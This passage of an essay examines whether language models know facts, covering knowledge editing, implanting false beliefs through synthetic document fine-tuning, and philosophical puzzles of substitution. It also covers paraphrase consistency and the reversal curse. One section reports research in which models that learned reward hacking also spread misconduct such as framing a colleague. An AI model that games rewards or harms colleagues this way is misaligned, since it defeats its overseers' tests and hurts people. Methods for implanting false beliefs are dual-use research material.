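Chen and colleagues then set the weights of the neurons for one phrasing to zero. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, this had some effect on the original question (0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1) but hardly any on rephrasings (0.04). For consistent facts, the two scores were similar (0.28 and 0.30). Zeroing the weights for all the phrasings together raised the effect on rephrasings of inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also lowered the score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged from 0.90 to 0.50 and roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

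They concluded that many neurons are tied to a question rather than a fact, and that attention selects the right ones for each question. They call this "query localization". It fits the failures that Niu and colleagues reported, since an edit tied to one wording would miss others. But two wordings could use different neurons to reach the same stored information, just as two entries in an index can lead to the same page.

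### Do the consequences follow?

A real change of belief also changes related beliefs. Cohen and colleagues (2023) called these further changes "ripple effects" and tested whether edits produce them. Niu and colleagues describe a similar test by Yao's team, in which an edit changed the computer scientist Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard. The edited model should then say that Humphrey studied in Boston, not Dublin. (Harvard is really in Cambridge, next to Boston.) Edits passed about 90% of tests with simple rephrasings but only about 50% of those that required a further inference like this one.

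It isn't always obvious what should follow from a false claim. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, a year on Earth might have a different length, or something else might keep it the same. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by implanting a description of a world in which the claim was true, instead of a single sentence. Each description was several paragraphs long and included background and likely consequences.

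They compared three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B to accept 24 such claims. The first was a persuasive prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, a newer editing method that, like ROME, links a subject to a new answer in the weights. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes about 40,000 documents that take the claim for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then train the target model further on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text. This changes the weights without anyone first deciding where the fact is.

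One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Both the prompted models and the models trained on the documents used the false temperature in tasks like these, but the edited models usually didn't.

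Slocum and colleagues challenged both the prompted and the trained models by telling them that they had learned something false and should answer from common sense, and by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave in, while the trained ones mostly held their position. In a version of the experiment with Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, the model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Document training worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the one about gravity. A model trained on that claim used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

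Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier, to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. When they applied it to the implanted claims, it generally classified those claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. But it did the same for prompted models, which abandoned the claims under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of firm belief.

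A stricter probe, trained on Llama 3.1 8B to find any single direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths, detected most of the falsehoods. It missed all those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about recent events before that cutoff. But detecting a falsehood doesn't show that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may have been responding to the unusually high number of words expressing surprise in the synthetic documents.

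In a side experiment relevant to the argument from failed edits, they kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied their diversity. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse when they had to apply the claim elsewhere. So the same answer to a direct question can come from a narrow association or from something more general, and varied training text favors the general kind. Models also learn most ordinary facts from varied text, so it is more plausible that ROME's failures come partly from the method itself, and that what a model originally learned about "Ottawa" was broader than the edit that replaced it.

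The comparison is a little unfair to editing because AlphaEdit is designed for short facts. Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into single sentences of the form "subject, old answer, new answer", and many claims didn't fit that form. Rephrasing each claim in more ways didn't help.

### Limits of implanted beliefs

Later studies have found that training on documents doesn't always have such broad effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports that training a model on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis shifted its attitudes on directly related questions, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behavior on practical tasks. Training on conversations with a liberal or conservative slant did change behavior on practical tasks.

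More surprisingly, an implanted belief can fail to affect what a model learns next. People's beliefs affect what they take from later experience, so we might expect implanted beliefs to do the same. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* using reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in a task to get a high score without doing the task properly. Models that learn to do this can also start behaving badly in unrelated ways, such as framing a colleague. Earlier researchers had found that using a prompt during training that describes reward hacking as acceptable largely prevents this spread.

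Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by instilling a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then passed tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues: it expressed the view, applied it to related tasks and defended it in debate. But once it had learned to reward hack, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the other models.

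The documents did steer later learning when they created a new association, between reward hacking and particular ethical views. Jose and Stastny therefore suggest that the method struggles to override associations a model already has. They targeted a view about what is acceptable, which may behave differently from a belief about oven temperatures. Still, their results show that a model can pass many kinds of behavioral tests for a belief without that belief affecting later learning as one would expect.

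Document training also normally requires a new training run for every claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to accept whatever claim appears inside a special tag in its prompt. The training documents covered thousands of false claims, and each document came after a tag containing its claim. They then tested the model on claims that weren't in the training data. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and the follow-up questions included how far above sea level Canada's capital is.

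A response counted as showing belief if it acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of such responses was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The model backed down more easily when challenged than models trained on a single claim did, but it kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, which training on a single claim had damaged.

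Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's activations into words and looked for terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were prominent when the original model processed a false claim in the tag, but not when the trained model did. This is some evidence that the trained model is not just play-acting, although Sutradhar and Roger define "believes" only as behaving as if the claim were true.

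In this case, editing the weights changed how the model treats claims in the tag, but didn't give it a belief about Canada's capital. The claim about New York was present only in the prompt and the activations it produced, so the model could act on one capital in one conversation and another in the next, with the same weights.

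## Must knowledge survive the substitution of equivalent words?

Someone who knows a proposition should still know it when it is stated in different words. Niu and colleagues relied on this idea when they checked whether an edit about "toothache" carried over to "tooth pain". But people often know something under one name and not under another. A student may know that Cicero was a Roman orator but not that Tully was, because nobody has told her that "Tully" is an old English name for Cicero. How much rewording knowledge should survive depends on what makes the expressions equivalent.

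### Leibniz's rule

The usual starting point is a principle from the seventeenth-century philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. He counted two terms as the same if either could replace the other in any statement *salva veritate*, which is Latin for "with the truth preserved". Logicians now generally use the principle in the other direction, as a rule of inference:

if a = b, then F(a) if and only if F(b)

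F( ) is a sentence with a gap, and a and b are expressions that can fill it. Since Cicero is Tully, "Cicero was a consul" and "Tully was a consul" are either both true or both false.

People use this formula for two different principles. On the first, which is about things, if a and b are the same thing, whatever is true of a is true of b. On the second, which is about words, swapping two names for the same thing never changes whether a sentence is true. Hogan (2014), in *Leibniz Did Not State Leibniz's Law*, distinguishes the two and argues that Leibniz did not state the law about things that now bears his name.

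The principle about things is very hard to deny, but the one about words has clear exceptions. The painter Giorgio Barbarelli was nicknamed "Giorgione", or "Big George", because of his size. So "Giorgione was so called because of his size" is true, but it becomes false if we replace "Giorgione" with "Barbarelli". The man has the same properties under either name, but the swap fails because "so called" refers back to the name itself. Substitution can also fail inside quotation marks, as Quine (1951) noted in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. The word "bachelor" has fewer than ten letters, but "unmarried man" doesn't.

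If swapping one expression for another makes a true sentence false, either the expressions weren't equivalent in the relevant way or the sentence was about more than the thing they name. According to *Propositional attitude statements* (Taylor, 1998), philosophers widely accept the second explanation for sentences about what someone believes. Such a sentence doesn't simply attribute a property to the object the belief is about.

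### Three strengths of equivalence

Two expressions may happen to refer to the same thing, refer to the same thing in every possible situation, or have the same meaning. Each relationship is stricter than the one before and makes swapping safe in more sentences.

| Equivalence | Example | Swapping preserves truth in | Swapping can fail in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same reference | "8" and "the number of planets" | "... is an even number" | "Necessarily, ... is greater than 7" |
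| Necessarily the same reference | "the only even prime" and "the positive square root of 4" | "Necessarily, ... is less than 3" | "Ann knows that ... is less than 3" |
| Same meaning | "toothache" and "tooth pain" | "Ann knows that dentists treat ...", if Ann understands both | "The expression '...' ends in 'e'" |

There could have been only six planets, but the square root of 4 had to be 2. Even so, Ann might know that the square root of 4 is less than 3 without having heard of prime numbers. Many philosophers would also put "Cicero" and "Tully" in the middle row, because if both names refer to one man, there is no possible situation in which Cicero is a consul and Tully isn't.

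Quine examined whether Leibniz's test could define sameness of meaning. On this proposal, two expressions are synonyms if they can be interchanged *salva veritate*, without changing any truth values, everywhere except inside words and quotations. He found that the strength of the test depends on what else can be expressed in the language. Suppose every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and our language contains only plain factual sentences. We could then swap "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" everywhere without changing any truth values, although the phrases differ in meaning.

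Adding the word "necessarily" to the language makes the test stricter. "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are bachelors" is true, and it stays true if we replace the last word with "unmarried men". Replacing "creatures with hearts" with "creatures with kidneys" in a similar sentence would make it false. But, as Quine argued, this works only if "necessarily" means something like "true just because of what the words mean", so we need to understand sameness of meaning before we can use the test to define it.

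Quine's conclusion is controversial, but his point about the richness of a language applies to language models. A model could treat two phrases alike in a thousand factual prompts just because they apply to the same things, so this wouldn't show that the model treats them as having the same meaning.

### The man in the mask

Aristotle discussed a case of failed substitution in *On Sophistical Refutations*, a guide to debating tricks. A questioner asks whether you know Coriscus, and you say yes. He then asks whether you know the man who is approaching, or the man in the mask, and you say no. But that man is Coriscus, so he concludes that you both know and don't know the same man.

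Aristotle replied that to be approaching is not the same as to be Coriscus. He held that only things that are "indistinguishable and one in essence" must share all their attributes, and "the man who is approaching" describes Coriscus by something that merely happens to be true of him. So someone can, without contradiction, know Coriscus and not know the man who is approaching. Aristotle found the same mistake in the argument that a dog is your father because it is a father and it is yours.

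Aristotle called this mistake the fallacy of accident. Scholars have long complained that the label is obscure. Gazziero (2015) argues in *Exempla docent* that "accident" here covers anything we can say of a subject, including what is essential to it. On this reading, the fallacy is to assume that a thing and whatever we say of it must have all the same attributes.

Others proposed a solution that may sound more natural today: you know and don't know the same man, but in different respects. Aristotle agreed that this can happen, for example when you know that someone is pale but don't realize that he is musical. But he rejected it as a solution to the puzzle because arguments with the same flaw should have the same solution, and this one doesn't work for the argument about the dog.

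Aristotle's example is about knowing a person, but it is easy to adapt to propositional knowledge. You can know that Coriscus is a musician without knowing that the man in the mask is one.

This complicates the claim by Niu and colleagues that what ROME manipulates reflects none of the "traditional tautologies" associated with knowledge since Aristotle. If one of these is supposed to be that knowledge survives replacing any term with another for the same thing, Aristotle rejected it. He did have a rule much like Leibniz's, but it is a test of whether two things are identical, not of whether somebody knows something about them. In a passage of the *Topics* that Gazziero quotes, he writes that if we can say something of one thing and not of another, they are not the same.

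### Frege and Lois Lane

The modern debate began with an article that the German logician Gottlob Frege published in 1892. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* explains his puzzle using Lois Lane, who admires Superman and works with Clark Kent but doesn't realize that they are the same man. One argument for restricting substitution goes like this:

1. If a competent speaker sincerely accepts a sentence on reflection, she believes what the sentence expresses. (Philosophers call this principle disquotation.)
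2. Lois accepts "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong".
3. If we could swap the names in reports of her beliefs, she would believe both that Clark Kent is strong and that he is not.
4. Anyone who believes a proposition and its negation is irrational.
5. Lois is not irrational. She is missing a piece of information, and she couldn't discover it just by thinking harder.
6. So we can't always swap the names.

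Knowledge is slightly different. Lois can't know that Clark Kent is not strong, because he is strong. But she does know that Superman is strong, and most people would deny that she knows that Clark Kent is. "Lois knows that ..." is therefore an opaque context, a sentence frame in which replacing a term with another term for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true.

Frege explained this by distinguishing an expression's reference, which is the thing it stands for, from its sense, which is the way it presents that thing. In an ordinary sentence, "Superman" and "Clark Kent" both refer to the same man. After "believes that" or "knows that", Frege held, they refer to their senses instead. Since their senses differ, the names refer to different things there, and Leibniz's rule has no exception.

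One difficulty is that the person making a report chooses its words. If Bob Smith says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics", he doesn't mean that Alice thinks of him as "I". Many people can believe that Bob Smith will solve the problem while each thinks of him differently. Followers of Frege can reply that the believer only has to think in a way similar to the one the reporter's words suggest, but they then have to explain how similar. The same difficulty arises when we say that GPT-2 XL knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. We chose those words, and the model's internal states may not draw the same distinctions.

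### Synonyms and translations

Frege's theory suggests that words with the same sense should be interchangeable even in reports of belief. The American philosopher Benson Mates cast doubt on this in 1950. His puzzle works with a pair of sentences like these:

- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that Ann has a toothache believes that Ann has a toothache.
- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that Ann has a toothache believes that Ann has tooth pain.

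The two sentences differ only in a pair of synonyms, since one repeats "toothache" and the other ends in "tooth pain". The first is surely true, but the second is false if even one person doubts it. Durand and Rattan (2022) report that the puzzle started as a passing remark and is still not well known, although Alonzo Church, Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, among others, took it up.

One reply is that the doubt is partly about words. Suppose someone thinks Fiona is an attorney but not a lawyer. The person's mistake seems to concern the word "attorney" more than Fiona, so a report of the belief that uses this word may be partly about the word, just as the "so called" sentence about Giorgione was partly about his name. This seems plausible for many such cases. Either way, we shouldn't require knowledge to survive every swap of synonyms in every sentence, since human knowledge might not meet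 that standard.

Kripke (1979) produced a similar puzzle without swapping any words. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French, and from what he hears about "Londres" he accepts "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbors. He now accepts "London is not pretty", but he doesn't realize that London is the city he calls "Londres", so he still accepts the French sentence.

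*Kripke's puzzle about belief* shows how we can contradict ourselves about whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. Pierre accepts the French sentence "Londres est jolie", so by disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true. A correct translation of a true sentence is also true, so Pierre believes that London is pretty. But he does not accept "London is pretty" in English. If failing to accept a sentence means not believing what it expresses, then he also doesn't believe that London is pretty.

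Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong in Pierre's case. Kripke blamed our ordinary practice of reporting beliefs, while Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, concluded that the case refutes a particular simple analysis of belief sentences. As Kripke observed, we can describe all the relevant facts if we choose the right terms. We can say what Pierre accepts in each language, how he learned it and which fact he is missing. The trouble arises only when we ask for a yes-or-no answer about what he believes. If a model answers differently in French and English, describing what it does in each language may likewise be more informative than a verdict on whether it "really" knows.

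### Does substitution only seem to fail?

Some philosophers, including Nathan Salmon, Scott Soames and David Braun, think that Lois does believe that Clark Kent is strong. In their view, a name contributes only the thing it refers to to a proposition. "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" therefore express the same proposition, so anyone who believes one believes the other. *Intuition and the Substitution Argument* formulates the view so that both "knows" and "believes" relate a person to the proposition that the that-clause expresses. Lois would then also know that Clark Kent is strong, even though she would deny it if asked.

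Salmon and Soames say that this sounds so wrong because we confuse what is misleading with what is false. If John never drinks, "John is sober today" is true but misleading, because it suggests that he isn't sober on other days. Similarly, "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" suggests that she would accept the sentence "Clark Kent is strong". On their view, the report is true even though that suggestion is false.

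These philosophers also have to explain how Lois can be rational while believing a proposition and its negation. They distinguish what someone believes from the way she believes it. Lois believes that the man is strong when she thinks of him as Superman and that he isn't when she thinks of him as Clark Kent. She would be irrational only if she believed both in the same way. Her rejection of the sentence "Clark Kent is strong" also doesn't show that she lacks the belief that he is strong, because she can hold that belief in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares inferring that she lacks it to concluding that Sally didn't walk to school because she didn't walk there naked.

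Critics doubt that the appeal to misleading suggestions works. On the standard theory of such suggestions, speakers must realize at some level that they mean more than they are literally saying. But ordinary speakers seem to think that "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is false, not that it is true but misleading. Braun agrees that this is a problem and instead explains our reaction by what the simpler sentences "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" suggest. In *Illogical Belief* (1989), Salmon answers other objections, from Kripke and Stephen Schiffer, by questioning principles about belief and reasoning that they seem to assume.

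We can decide how to treat models without settling this dispute, because Frege and Salmon would both say that Lois knows Superman is strong despite her mistake about Clark Kent. Frege would say that she knows one proposition but not another, while Salmon would say that she knows a single proposition but fails to recognize it in other words.

### Reports, answers and edits

To say that a model's knowledge survives substitution could mean at least three things, which require different evidence.

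The requirement could be a claim about our reports of knowledge. Ottawa was once called Bytown. If "GPT-2 XL knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada" is true, is it also true that GPT-2 XL knows that the city once called Bytown is the capital? The answer depends largely on how "knows that" works in English, so experiments on the model alone can't settle it. Strictly speaking, Leibniz's rule applies only to this reading of the requirement, because the rule concerns the truth of sentences, not anyone's behavior.

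The substitution requirement could be a claim about the model's answers, such as that it produces "Ottawa" after both "The capital of Canada is" and "Canada's capital is". Experimenters can easily check this. But to infer from a wrong answer that the model lacks the knowledge, they need something like the principle that caused trouble in Pierre's case, which says that anyone who doesn't accept a sentence doesn't believe what it expresses. If that principle is too strong for people, it is probably too strong for models.

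The claim could instead be that if researchers edit a model to change its answer to one sentence, its answers to equivalent sentences change too. This is less closely tied to knowledge, since it also depends on whether the edit changed everything relevant that the model had stored.

The toothache example shows that a model can answer consistently across different wordings even when an edit to one wording doesn't spread to the others. Before Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, it recommended a dentist for "toothache", "tooth pain" and "odontalgia" alike. The example of Canada's capital is similar, since the unedited model got the sentence right in both directions but the edit didn't spread, although these two examples cover only a few prompts.

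### What each published test measures

Niu and colleagues present their new tests as tests of symmetry and synonymy, but the tests involve several logical relationships, not all of which are substitutions. The last row of this table shows the classic philosophical case, which their tests do not include.

| Original sentence | Related sentence | Relationship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa | Canada's capital is Ottawa | Trivial rewording |
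| A dentist treats a toothache | A dentist treats tooth pain | Synonymy |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa | Ottawa is the capital of Canada | Symmetry of identity |
| Anaxagoras works in the field of philosophy | Anaxagoras is a philosopher | Inference |
| Watts Humphrey studied at Harvard | Watts Humphrey studied in Boston | Inference |
| Cicero was an orator | Tully was an orator | Co-referring names |

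Replacing "toothache" with "tooth pain" tests synonymy. Earlier researchers had used synonyms only to reword the relation in a fact, but Niu and colleagues also used them to replace the names of the things the fact is about.

Reversing the sentence about Ottawa doesn't replace any term with an equivalent one. If we read "is" as "is identical to", the reversal tests symmetry, the principle that if a = b then b = a. If we read the sentence as describing a relation between a city and a country, reversing it is like changing "Romeo loves Juliet" to "Juliet is loved by Romeo". Some very strict criteria of synonymy treat even those two sentences as different in meaning, but on most ordinary views they mean the same thing. The large symmetry test relied not only on symmetry but also on the assumption that a city is the capital of only one country.

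The test with Anaxagoras is labeled "synonym", but getting from the field to the occupation requires the extra premise that someone who works in philosophy is a philosopher. That step isn't always possible. Niu and colleagues had to discard entries such as one listing the historian Mark Mazower's field as "Balkans", because no occupation matched. The test therefore belongs with the one about Watts Humphrey, which also requires an extra premise, that Harvard is in Boston.

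In their grammar experiment, an edit to the verb for "the authors" left "the pilots" with a plural verb. This doesn't test substitution either, because authors and pilots are different people, and Leibniz's rule doesn't imply that what is true of one group is true of the other.

### What a failure would show

A model can know a fact about someone and still get it wrong when the question uses another name for that person. If a model states that Cicero was an orator but gets the question wrong for Tully, it may be like a student who has never heard the name Tully. We should also check whether it can say that Tully is Cicero. If it can, it has both facts available but has failed to combine them. People do this too, especially when nothing prompts them to think of both facts at once, so the failure doesn't show that the model lacks either one.

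Failed inferences are similar. Someone can know that Humphrey went to Harvard and not know where Harvard is, or know both facts and never connect them. If this happened all the time, we would doubt how well the person understands the subject, but we wouldn't usually conclude that they don't know where Humphrey studied.

What a failure with a synonym shows depends largely on whether the speaker understands both expressions. Many people know that dentists treat toothache but couldn't say who treats odontalgia, because they don't know the word. If a model recommended a dentist for "toothache" but not for "tooth pain", yet used both terms correctly everywhere else, the failure would be hard to explain by a gap in vocabulary. We would then have reason to suspect that its answer depended on the word "toothache".

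A model's failure to reverse a sentence is stronger evidence against knowledge if the model denies the reversed version than if it can't complete it. Recall often works better in one direction. A student of French may understand *grenouille* immediately but fail to recall it when asked for the French word for "frog". But if someone told us that the capital of Canada is Ottawa and then denied that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, despite understanding the question, we would wonder what they had meant the first time.

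A model's failure is hardest to excuse when the rewording is trivial. "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Canada's capital is Ottawa" use the same names and express the same relation, so the failure can't be blamed on a missing identity, an unfamiliar word or an extra premise. Frege and Salmon disagree about whether sentences with different names for the same thing express one proposition, but neither has any reason to say that these two sentences express different propositions or present Ottawa in different ways. A single slip would prove little, since people make slips too. But if a model regularly answered "Ottawa" to one wording and "Toronto" to the other, we would have little reason to think that the state behind its correct answer was about the proposition that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, even if we could predict its answer to each prompt.

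## Do models give the same answer when the wording changes?

Unedited models usually give the same answer when the wording changes, but how often depends on the model and the kind of change. Testing unedited models avoids the problem that an edited model's failures may come from the edit.

The results are evidence about whether a single internal state produces all of a model's answers about Canada's capital, or whether each wording has its own association with "Ottawa". Suppose a model gets 80% of facts right under each of five wordings. If a single state per fact produces all five answers, the model should get the same facts right each time, so about 80% of facts would be right under all five wordings. If each fact has five associations that succeed or fail independently, only about 33% (0.8⁵) would be.

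Real results tend to fall in between and can be misleading. If a fact appears often in the training text, a model might learn a strong but separate association for each of five wordings and answer all five correctly. A better test is to teach the model a fact in one wording and ask about it in another. If a single state produces the answers to all the wordings, the model shouldn't need further training to answer.

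### Paraphrases

The standard measure of consistency comes from Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They collected 328 phrasings of 38 relations, such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___", and compared a model's answers for every pair of phrasings. With n phrasings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

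consistency = pairs with the same answer / all pairs

Suppose a model answers "Ottawa" to four of five phrasings and "Toronto" to the fifth. The five answers form 10 pairs, of which 6 match, so the consistency is 0.6.

The larger version of BERT scored 61.1% for consistency. It got 48.1% of facts right with the standard phrasing, but only 29.5% with every phrasing. Even the 29.5% may be too high, because Elazar and colleagues only let models choose from a list of possible answers for each relation. Consistency alone is no evidence of knowledge, since a rule that always picks the most common answer on the list would be perfectly consistent and would get 23.1% of facts right with every phrasing.

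Newer models do better, but their overall scores can hide many changes in their answers from one wording to another. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks for changes in meaning. The models always chose the most probable next token, so any change in the answer came from the wording, not random sampling. On short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 37.4% on average over all the wordings. Yet for 29.7% of the questions, its mark changed with the wording.

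Each answer was marked "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Some of the changes were therefore between a wrong answer and no answer, and two different wrong answers counted as the same. GPT-4.1 may have switched between right and wrong on fewer than 29.7% of the questions, and its answer may have changed in some way on more than 29.7%.

Calderon and colleagues compared two styles of phrasing in 13 models and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests. Neither style was harder overall, but a model could still have answered some questions correctly in only one style.

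Faghih's team found that larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent than smaller ones, and that step-by-step reasoning also helped, though neither removed the inconsistency. They describe a correct answer to at least one wording as a sign of "latent" knowledge. That seems a little generous, since a model that gets several attempts has more chances to guess correctly.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, deliberately looked for difficult paraphrases. They trained a small model to reword questions so that the meaning stayed the same but another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, got them wrong. They then tried the paraphrases on other models, using only questions that each model had answered correctly in the original wording. With the stronger of their two paraphrasing models, the results on three sets of questions were:

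| Model | Wrong on a single paraphrase | Wrong on at least one of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38–48% | 82–87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38–50% | 50–65% |
| GPT-5 | 6–10% | 15–26% |

These figures are closer to the worst case than to everyday use. They also depend on a language model's judgment of whether each paraphrase kept the question's meaning, and some of the original correct answers may have been lucky guesses. GPT-5 still got more than 90% of the questions right after a single paraphrase written to cause errors, so its failures look like occasional slips. The smaller model's correct answers seem to depend much more on the wording.

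### Other names for the same thing

Changing the name in a question is a harder test than paraphrasing the question, because the model may not connect the new name to the same person or thing. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 16,000 alternative names and spellings from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. They then changed only the name in each question. When they asked for David Guetta's occupation, the open model Pythia-12B answered "DJ", but when they asked for the occupation of Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, it answered "actor".

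None of the 13 models tested was fully consistent, including GPT-4o-mini and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. Changes in spelling or punctuation mattered least. Aliases and abbreviations caused more trouble, and initials such as "NYT" were especially difficult.

In a preliminary test of Pythia-12B on 14,489 pairs of questions, the model was right about 49% of the time when the question used the title of the Wikipedia article and 34% of the time when it used the other name. If success with one name were unrelated to success with the other, the model would have been right with both about 17% of the time (0.49 × 0.34). It was right with both 30% of the time, close to the maximum possible of 34%. Part of this overlap must come from questions that are easy to guess under any name, but it would be surprising if the model's answers under the two names relied on nothing in common.

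Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each name appeared in the training text. A model's accuracy with a name such as "Jack Back" rose with the total number of mentions of the person under any name, even after the researchers controlled for the frequency of that particular name. If the model learned facts separately for each name, only that name's frequency should matter. For alternative names, the frequency of the name itself usually mattered as well. The correlations were weak, mostly below 0.2, but they are consistent with a model's access to a fact depending partly on the name and partly on what it has learned about the person under other names.

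Some of the failures probably occur because the model doesn't recognize that two names belong to the same thing, like the student who has never heard that Cicero is Tully. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether two names belonged to the same thing, it answered yes for only 33% of the pairs that did. But this doesn't explain all the failures, because the model recognized initials and long versions of names about equally well, yet answered questions more consistently when they used the long versions.

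### Other languages

Translating a question changes all its words. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extended Elazar's phrasings to 45 languages and found that models were even less consistent in other languages than in English. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly asked four newer models (Gemma 3, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Maverick) for the same facts in different languages and found that their answers varied systematically with the language.

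A model's answers in two languages can agree on most facts even if it learned each set separately. If it is right 90% of the time in both English and French, it must be right in both for at least 80% of facts. For this reason, *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) compares the consistency of different methods separately for pairs in which both answers are right, one is right or neither is. A model that is always wrong also agrees with itself perfectly. To avoid rewarding this, *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes the claims that a model judges correctly in English and measures what share it still judges correctly in another language.

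One likely cause of inconsistency is that models fail to match names across languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) tested 2,619 facts in 17 languages and found that models were more consistent between two languages when they could translate the names of the people and things in the facts. This fits Yona and colleagues' evidence that "Paris" usually leads to the same entity cell in several languages. A model might store a fact once but fail to retrieve it when given an unfamiliar name.

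How much the languages share also seems to depend on training. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. One method, which rewarded models for consistency across languages, was associated with less specialization by language inside the network. So how far "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and its French translation draw on the same state may vary from model to model.

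### The reversal curse

In all these tests, the researchers had little control over how the models had first learned the facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, avoided this problem by training GPT-3 further on made-up facts about invented people. For some of these people, all 30 versions of each fact put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others, the description always came first. The team then asked GPT-3 about the facts in new wordings and in both orders.

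| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% score is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The same-order scores show that GPT-3 could apply what it had learned to wordings it hadn't seen, which is evidence that it hadn't learned a separate association for every sentence. But it could apply almost none of this when the order was reversed. Given the description, it didn't even assign the correct name a higher probability than a random name from the training data. Larger models did no better, and adding other people's facts in both orders to the training data didn't help.

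Berglund and colleagues called this failure the reversal curse. It is less mysterious if we look at what training rewards. For a sentence of the form "A is B", training adjusts the weights to increase

log P(A) + log P(is | A) + log P(B | A is)

The last term is the log-probability of B after "A is". There is no term for P(A | B is), the probability of A after "B is", so nothing directly trains the model to produce the name from the description. Berglund and colleagues tentatively suggest that training adds information about B to the model's representation of A, but not the other way around. Similarly, a printed phone book makes it easy to find a number from a name but very slow to find a name from a number.

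The failure almost disappears when the original sentence is in the prompt. GPT-3 models of four sizes then reversed 97–100% of the facts. The prompt gives the model activations for both the name and the description, and attention can carry the name forward when the question repeats the description. So these models can infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the sentence is in the prompt, but they fail when they have to rely on what training left in the weights. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion through controlled experiments, tracing the failure to word order rather than to a misunderstanding of inverse relations.

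Reversing a fact sometimes requires changing the relation as well as swapping the names. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the task has to specify the correct inverse relation. For example, "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise".

Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him when asked for her son. In the same test, they asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked for a child of each of these parents, GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs.

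This second experiment is weaker evidence than the first. The researchers kept only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so it could hardly have done better on the reverse questions. They also didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold personal information. Such training probably doesn't fully explain the result, however, because Llama-1 models without it were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

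### What later models and training methods changed

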